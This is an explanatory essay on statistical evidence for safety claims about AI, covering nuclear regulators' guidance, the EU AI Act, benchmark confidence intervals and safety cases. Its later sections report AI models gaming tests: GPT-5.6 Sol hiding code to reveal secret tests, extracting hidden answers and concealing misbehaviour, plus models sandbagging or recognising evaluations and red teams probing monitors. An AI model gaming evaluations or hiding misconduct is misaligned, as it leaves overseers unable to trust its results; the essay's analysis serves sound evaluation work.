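ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, goes further. According to Adelard, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, developers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods for the second, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. The report is guidance and adds no failure targets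 for learned components.

### Placing the safety claim on the rest of the system

The three regulators recommend the simplest suitable technology, which may mean using no AI. If a plant uses AI, they suggest adding conventional protection that prevents unknown failures from causing harm. The developer then makes the safety claim about the whole system, and much of that claim depends on parts that engineers already know how to assess.

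The arithmetic explains the appeal of this approach. Suppose an AI controller sometimes makes a mistake that would cause an accident if nothing intervened, and a separate protection system fails to intervene once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, then

accidents per year = dangerous mistakes per year × 1/10,000

With a protection system in place, the controller can make a dangerous mistake once in ten years and the plant will still keep accidents below one in 100,000 years. Thirty years of operation without such a mistake, for example three years at ten similar plants, would demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. Without the protection system, the demonstration would take 300,000 years. The regulator still needs a failure rate for the AI, but the protection system makes the required rate one that testing can demonstrate.

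Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that opened in 1995, uses this principle for conventional software. Its main protection system runs on computers, and a simpler second system uses no software. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out what an assessor may conclude from such a pair. If the complex system fails on a share p of demands, and q is the probability that the simple one contains any design fault, then the probability that design faults make both fail on the same demand is at most

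p × q

If the simple system has no design faults, it never fails because of one. If it has one, at worst it fails on every demand that the complex system fails on, which is a share p of all demands. If p is 1 in 100 and the probability q that the simple system has a design fault is 1 in 1,000, the chance that design faults make both systems fail on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The assessor doesn't have to assume that the two systems fail independently, which the experiments with multiple program versions had shown to be unsafe. But q is a judgement about the quality of the simple design, and the calculation leaves out broken hardware and faulty shared sensors.

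Engineers can also limit the AI's outputs. For example, a network might choose a valve opening while a conventional circuit keeps the opening between 20% and 60%. If every opening in that range is safe, a wrong choice only reduces efficiency. Adelard remarks that a random number generator would pass this test too, so the developer also has to show that the network is worth having. The limits must also cover combinations and sequences of outputs. Two valve settings may be safe separately but dangerous together, and a network that reacts strongly to sensor noise may swing a valve back and forth within the permitted range.

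Some tasks allow a check before anyone uses the output. If a network proposes a thousand designs for a component and a trusted simulation can identify the good ones, the network's failure rate hardly matters. It can be wrong 999 times and still supply a good design, though an error in the simulation could let a bad one through.

An AI system can affect safety even if it has no connection to the protection system. The regulators describe a program that analyses a plant's turbine maintenance records and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbines might then shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too. If such events become three times as common, the unchanged protection system has three times as many chances to fail.

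### When simple protection is unavailable

Protection by architecture works only if a simpler system can recognise danger and act in time. A pressure switch can detect excessive pressure, but no simple device can tell whether a camera image contains a person. The same problem affects systems that plan their own actions. Adelard considers it unlikely that engineers can identify every sequence of actions such a system might choose, so a monitor could react only once the plant was entering a dangerous state. A fence around a robot may still work, because it limits the harm without having to predict the robot's actions.

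A monitor that is itself a learned model raises the same difficulty as the model it monitors. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs has to learn from the training data what is familiar, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for doing this.

People can sometimes take over, but only if they notice the problem and have time to act. The three regulators therefore distinguish AI whose output somebody can check before use, such as advice on maintaining a safety system, from AI that acts too quickly for anyone to check. They also note that operators may stop watching a system that has worked well for months. When neither people nor conventional equipment can prevent severe consequences, the regulators see no good way to justify using AI at present, though they accept that better verification methods could change this.

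Under British law, operators must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may also be able to justify a risky system by arguing that it removes a larger risk. The three regulators give the example of a robot that replaces people working in a glove box, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. The robot might damage the container, but the workers certainly receive less radiation. This argument works well when the benefit is large and the possible damage is small. If the two are close, the operator has to estimate the missing probability that the robot will fail.

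### NASA on evidence and confidence

Regulators ask for evidence in all these arguments, but safety engineers haven't agreed on what the word means. In *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) find no commonly accepted limits on the word's use, even within a single field. They point out that a fact is evidence only for a particular conclusion, and that its value as evidence depends on background beliefs that people often leave unstated.

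They propose four steps for making an appeal to evidence explicit. The engineer states the fact, then the conclusion, then the background beliefs that an intelligent opponent could dispute while accepting the fact. Finally, the engineer joins these into an argument with a qualifier such as "likely", since facts about the world rarely guarantee a conclusion. In one of their examples, the fact is that a program meets the aviation software standard DO-178C, and the conclusion is that it satisfies its requirements. The background belief is that the standard ensures adequate quality, and they mention neural networks as a technique that such a standard might not suit.

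The method is useful for a test like the one at the start of this section, where the fact is that a network handled 3,000 simulated demands without a failure and the conclusion is that it will fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 real ones. An opponent could accept the result but doubt any of three things the binomial formula assumes: that the simulated accidents resemble real ones, that the developers tested only one version, and that the plant's computer runs exactly the same network.

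McCardel and colleagues advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence. This is good advice about attempts to express confidence in a whole safety argument as one number, but it is too strict for the 0.1% limit, which measures only sampling uncertainty and is correct if the background beliefs are correct.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve ways to calculate confidence that a system is safe. An analyst typically assigns a degree of belief to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these into an overall confidence. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, which link uncertain statements through conditional probabilities. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which represent disbelief and lack of knowledge separately. The last takes a weighted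 average.

Most proposers had demonstrated their technique with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples for ten of the techniques, then looked for similar cases with implausible answers and found them for nine of the twelve. Only two proposals included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether a critical system may enter service.

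A combination rule can go wrong. In one of the proposals, confidence that a computation is correct is a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof that the program meets that specification. If the specification is almost certainly wrong and the proof almost certainly right, equal weights give medium confidence, even though a program that follows a wrong specification will compute the wrong thing.

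A technique with a known counterexample might still lead to better decisions, on average, than expert judgement alone, and its proposers could try to show this by experiment or by studying past systems. But accidents in well-designed systems are rare, so it would take a long time to find out whether arguments rated at 99% fail less often than those rated at 90%.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a much wider range of systems than a nuclear regulator does, from software that grades exams to safety components in the electricity supply, though cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own rules. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it sets no general numerical level. In the instructions for use, the provider,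 usually the developer, must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured.

The Act lets the required level of performance depend on a system's intended purpose, because a single limit for every system would make little sense. IDx-DR missed about 13% of patients with the disease and was still useful for screening, while a reactor protection system that missed 13% of emergencies would be unacceptable. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but it doesn't specify how to choose the thresholds or how many cases to test. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

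Two providers could therefore both declare an accuracy of 95%, even if one's system got 95 of 100 random cases right and the other's got 9,500 of 10,000. The binomial calculation gives a 95% lower limit of about 90% for the first system and 94.6% for the second. Article 15 doesn't expressly require either provider to report this limit.

Under Article 15, providers can also make a system robust through its architecture, using technical redundancy such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn in use, providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data for later versions.

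Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply the details. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry. That month the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The planned standards include one on accuracy and robustness.

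The delay contributed to an amendment postponing the Act's high-risk requirements. They were originally due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

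### Statistically valid testing

In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, Bernhard Nessler, Thomas Doms and Sepp Hochreiter argued in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that it neglected the most important evidence. They criticised both the draft and the standards work for treating real guarantees of performance as unrealistic. They feared that an assessment without such guarantees would give the public false confidence, and they wanted every conformity assessment to centre on a statistical test.

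For the test, the developer first defines the application domain precisely enough for somebody to draw a random sample from it. "Medical images" is too vague, but "retinal photographs of adults with diabetes who visit these clinics this year" would do. The assessor then sets a minimum performance based on the risk, and the system must reach it on independent random cases from the domain.

Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 1%. At 95% confidence, a system passes with no errors in 299 cases, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. The developer has to choose one of these plans before the test, because adding cases until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. A small test can reject a good system. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-case test only 22% of the time. With 2,000 cases and up to 12 errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to about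 79%, while a system with an error rate of 1% or more would still pass less than 5% of the time.

The proposal would extend the IDx-DR trial's approach to other high-risk systems. It would also specify most of what Article 15 leaves open, including the population, the limit and the confidence.

The definition of the domain is the weakest point, because inputs may change after the test. If a hospital buys a new camera, the developer can exclude it from the domain, which keeps the claim true but makes the product less useful. In fraud detection, the people being checked may change their behaviour because of the system. The test also cannot measure the rate of very rare failures, for the reasons given in the section on driverless cars.

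Some high-risk uses have no clear right answer. When a recruitment program rejects applicants, the company never learns whether they would have done the job well. Testing the program against past hiring decisions would measure its agreement with recruiters, including any unfair habits they had, much as MYCIN's judges measured its agreement with their own prescriptions. Each important group of people also needs its own minimum level of performance and enough cases to test it.

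These limits don't justify skipping a test where one is possible. If a developer cannot explain how to draw a sample from the intended domain, a declared accuracy of 95% has no clear meaning for that domain. The Royal Statistical Society's 2026 advice supports this view. The Society wants regulators to adopt a common statistical framework, which would give providers less freedom than Article 15 does to choose how they measure and report errors.

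In their 2025 report, the National Academies find that machine learning and safety engineering have different cultures and standards, and set out research priorities for bringing the two fields together and improving safety, testing and evaluation. For the nuclear industry, Adelard lists eleven research topics, including the limits of testing and possible alternatives to it. Adelard recommends that any assurance framework start with systems that have at most limited control, such as one that adjusts a single valve, before covering fully autonomous ones.

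## Large language models: benchmark scores as evidence of safety

Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter wanted developers to define a system's domain precisely enough to draw a random sample from it. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict the next token in a vast collection of text and then to follow instructions. The same model may summarise a contract for one user and write software for another, and as an agent it can operate a computer by itself for hours.

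Without a fixed task there is no single error rate to measure, and good results on one task may not carry over to a similar one. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite an experiment in which consultants with access to AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. There is no agreed population of inputs either, since people send a model whatever they like, and their requests change as models improve. Developers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. (The generalisation bounds that exist for language models are far too weak to replace them.)

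A language model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In one study that Konrad and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83 at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, compared with 0.92 for people. In another, researchers prompted or trained models to do badly only on tests of dangerous abilities. The problem seems to be growing. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

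### An interval for a benchmark score

Even so, a score needs an interval. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

This uses the central limit theorem to treat the score as approximately normal. If a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, p is 85% and the interval runs from 80.1% to 89.9%.

Benchmark questions often come in groups, for example five questions about each of 40 passages. If the model misunderstands a passage, it may get all five wrong. In 2024 Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended a standard error that allows for this:

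(1/n) · √( sum over groups of (sum of (sᵢ − p) within the group)² )

Here sᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If errors within a group tend to occur together, their deviations add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same passage would multiply the standard error by √3. The interval would widen to between 76.4% and 93.6%, and the 200 questions would give about as much information as 67 independent ones. Miller found that on some popular benchmarks the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one.

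In 2025 Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova argued that nobody should use the normal approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many newer benchmarks have few questions because good ones are expensive to write.

| Method | 28 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 84.4% to 102.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson interval | 78.7% to 98.2% | 88.6% to 100% |
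| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely beforehand | 78.6% to 98.0% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Exact binomial | 77.9% to 99.2% | 88.4% to 100% |

The normal approximation allows an accuracy above 100% in the first case and implies no uncertainty in the second. The other three methods give similar results and are no harder to calculate. All four give almost the same answer for large benchmarks, so the dispute mainly concerns small ones. Bowyer and colleagues are right about those, which include many of the hardest tests.

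All these intervals treat the questions as a random sample from a larger population of similar questions. Usually the benchmark's developers wrote or collected whatever questions they could, and the larger population is only an assumption of the formula.

### Claims to be the best model

Developers more often claim that a model is "state of the art" than that its error rate is below a limit. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined how much evidence supports such claims on ten public leaderboards, covering language, speech, images, video, tables and time series. For each pair among the leading models, Oh took the one with the better average score and asked three questions:

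- Is the average lead more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks?
- Does the model win on more than 60% of the tasks?
- Does it stay ahead unless someone removes more than 20% of the tasks?

Across all ten leaderboards, the winner failed at least one check in 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%). The failure rate was 39% on MMLU, a language benchmark with 57 subjects, and 75% on a time-series benchmark. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, which are also the models most often claimed to be the best. The top two were 0.07 percentage points apart.

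The third check is stricter than it looks, because it removes the tasks most favourable to the winner. On MMLU, a model fails if deleting some set of 11 subjects would reverse the ranking. But Oh doesn't propose the checks as a standard that comparisons must meet, and found that many comparisons still failed at least one check with looser thresholds.

Adding tasks may not lower the failure rates, which hardly changed when Oh sampled between 7 and 57 of the MMLU subjects. Oh accepts that the ranking is still useful to someone who only wants the model with the best average. It is of little use to a regulator, because the top-ranked model may still be unsafe.

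### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, has developed a measure that is easier to interpret than a percentage. It gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, and records how long human experts take to do the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

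1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k controls how quickly success declines with length. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task in human working time, and the model itself may finish much faster.

METR estimated the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The 95% interval for the second figure is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few to show where it fails.

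A 50% success rate is also far below what a safety claim needs. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes. The 7-minute figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to raise the score. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The performance estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts.

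| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The standard method's interval contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for the choice of tasks but not for the choice of scoring rule, which changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

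The right way to score attempts in which a model cheated depends on the claim. An employer who wants the work done properly should count them as failures. But if the claim is that a model is too weak to be dangerous, counting them as failures is the least cautious choice, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding these attempts removes the data on several long tasks, the tasks that would show how far the model's abilities extend.

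METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times came from a very small and biased sample of people. This is a serious criticism, since METR measures every model against those times. If these people were twice as fast as typical programmers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, although the growth rate would stay the same.

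METR released a new version in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where a task requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

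### Faulty questions

A scoring rule can also be wrong for individual questions. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether models' solutions to 500 real software problems are correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. For a model that scores 80%, the sampling margin on 500 problems is only 3.5 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores. The two errors push scores in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

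The audit covered only problems that models tended to fail, so it couldn't show how often the tests accept a wrong solution, which would be the more worrying mistake for a safety claim.

### Does the test measure what the claim is about?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark for harmlessness might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. So might a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison but answers the same question when it is split into three harmless-looking parts. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around the score but wouldn't fix either problem.

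In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published a systematic review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half were meant to measure something without a clear or agreed definition, such as reasoning. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, and 27% relied on convenience samples, meaning questions that were easy to obtain. For example, they note that questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score may not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

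A developer can check construct validity by comparing benchmark results with performance on real work. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into an index of AI capabilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

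OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents inside the company succeed at research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models.

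In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. The October figures suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while METR's standard method had already given 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But the two estimates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and the company itself estimates the human times and success rates.

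There are good reasons to expect such a gap. In a list that Witkin quotes, METR's researchers point out that a computer can score all their tasks automatically, that the tasks involve no other agents, and that few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of limited resources. The gap is a reason to discount the benchmark as evidence that a model is useful. But it may not support a claim that the model is too weak to do harm, because someone attacking a computer system may have an automatic way to tell whether the attack worked, as in the benchmark.

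### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 test requests and gets no harmful answers. The 95% upper binomial confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 0.03%. If users send 100 million similar requests a day, a failure rate at that limit would produce about 30,000 harmful answers a day.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to forecast such failures from results that look safe. A model chooses each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so every request has some probability p of producing a given harmful answer. If that answer is a specific text, a developer can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even when p is far too small for the answer to appear in a test.

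Jones and colleagues then look only at the highest values of p. Using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, they assume that −ln p for the riskiest request falls as a power of the number of requests. For example, suppose the highest p is 2 in a billion among 100 requests and 4.5 in 100,000 among 10,000 requests. Then −ln p is 20 and 10 respectively, so it halves when the number of requests grows a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, −ln p is 5 for a million requests and 2.5 for 100 million, which makes the highest p 0.7% and 8%.

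The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the test, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. They are useful because a developer can act before the failure happens. But the test requests must come from the same distribution as those in use. An attacker who searches for weak points does not draw requests at random, and a new kind of request may have a different tail. Also, unlike the binomial limit, the extrapolation has no theorem that guarantees its accuracy for a particular model.

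The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of failure without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. The probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, and 1% if they are always active together. The hard part is learning enough about the network to know which figure is closer to the truth.

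One of ARC's methods works through the network layer by layer. It represents the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, by a normal distribution with the right means and covariances. It then calculates the best normal approximation for the next layer, and so on up to the output. Unlike the verifiers for ACAS Xu, it is meant to give a good estimate rather than a proof.

ARC's researchers have described a simple case in which this fails. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. An approximation that doesn't retain how the first result was computed treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree only half the time.

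In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested several methods of estimating the probability of a rare event in language models with one, two and four layers. The event was that the model rated a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and gave each method about 65,000 runs. Methods based on modelling activations did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which draws more inputs that favour the event and gives each of them less weight, did better still.

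Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the event, which is the limitation ARC wants to escape. For a real model, all these methods also need a realistic distribution of inputs and an automatic way to detect catastrophic outputs. A four-layer network choosing one unpredictable token is very different from a model sabotaging a power station.

### What a test of outputs cannot show

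Some critics of AI evaluations argue that a black-box test, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, supports no conclusion about other inputs without further assumptions. They describe two extreme hypothetical models. The first is only a table of answers to the test questions, so it passes a test of its abilities but can't answer anything else. The second detects test inputs and sends them to a harmless component, so it looks safe in every test but may be dangerous in use.

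Nobody believes that current models work exactly like this, but the critics argue that ruling it out is itself an assumption, and that people who make different assumptions will interpret the same result differently. The binomial limit avoids this problem by explicitly assuming that the test cases are a random sample of the cases in use. If they are, the table fails the test and the second model can't distinguish the test from ordinary use. Developers can come close to this for everyday requests by testing on recorded conversations, but they have to invent test cases for rare and dangerous situations, and a model is most likely to recognise invented cases.

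Evidence from a model's internals might help in interpreting safety scores. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so the original results had been too favourable, which researchers would not have learned from the outputs alone.

Konrad and colleagues accept that such evidence is valuable but argue against requiring it before a model is used. One medical study they cite found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in the model's internal representations and how well the model's answers reflected it. So a model can represent a danger internally and still fail to warn the user. Other researchers found that prompting and further training steered models better than adjusting their internal features did.

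Konrad and colleagues also compare models with surgeons, whom hospitals authorise on the basis of exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the threat of losing their licence, without any theory of how a surgeon's brain works. The comparison works well for medical advice or credit decisions, where mistakes come to light and somebody can withdraw the system. It is weaker for a model that might behave well until it has a chance to do great harm, because monitoring can't undo a disaster. They acknowledge that a model that recognises tests also undermines outside checks.

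Evidence from inside a model also depends on assumptions. Researchers usually find a feature for deception by comparing examples of honest and dishonest text, and then have to assume that the same feature would be active when a model deceives someone in a new way. They need more tests to find out how often that is true.

### Safety cases for frontier training

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases in frontier training, the training of the most capable models. A developer would then have to argue that a training run is acceptably safe, instead of only publishing test scores.

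In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments such a case could use. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, and tests of dangerous abilities would provide the evidence. These tests become less useful as models improve, and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain their results can be.

A developer can also argue that safeguards would stop a harmful model. To test this, a team plays the part of the model and tries to get past the monitors. If the monitors catch all 300 independent attempts, the binomial upper limit on the share they miss is 1%. This limit holds only for attempts like the team's, so the developer also has to show that the model would not find better ones.

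The last argument for current models is that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. The evidence would come from behavioural tests, internal features and records of the model's behaviour inside the company. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how difficult this evidence is to interpret. The model cheated and sometimes tried to conceal misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this, since it suggests that worse tendencies would also be found. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Either a safer model or a more deceptive one could then produce a clean record. METR adds that a conventional test before release can't settle the matter, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

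Safety engineers have not agreed on what counts as evidence even for simpler systems, so the assessment of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

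Konrad and colleagues propose a checklist with six items: a defined area of use, a way to check the outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. If any item is missing, the system may not go into use, however good the others are. A high benchmark score therefore cannot make up for a missing safeguard. But the checklist shows only whether each item is present and well documented, and does not measure how often the system fails. It also suits a hospital's use of a model better than a training run, which has no users yet.

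Reviewers may be unable to publish the evidence for their conclusions, as in a METR case from November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Six people from METR are also getting what Anthropic calls "employee-like" access to its offices and staff, but whether this continues depends on the company's own policy.
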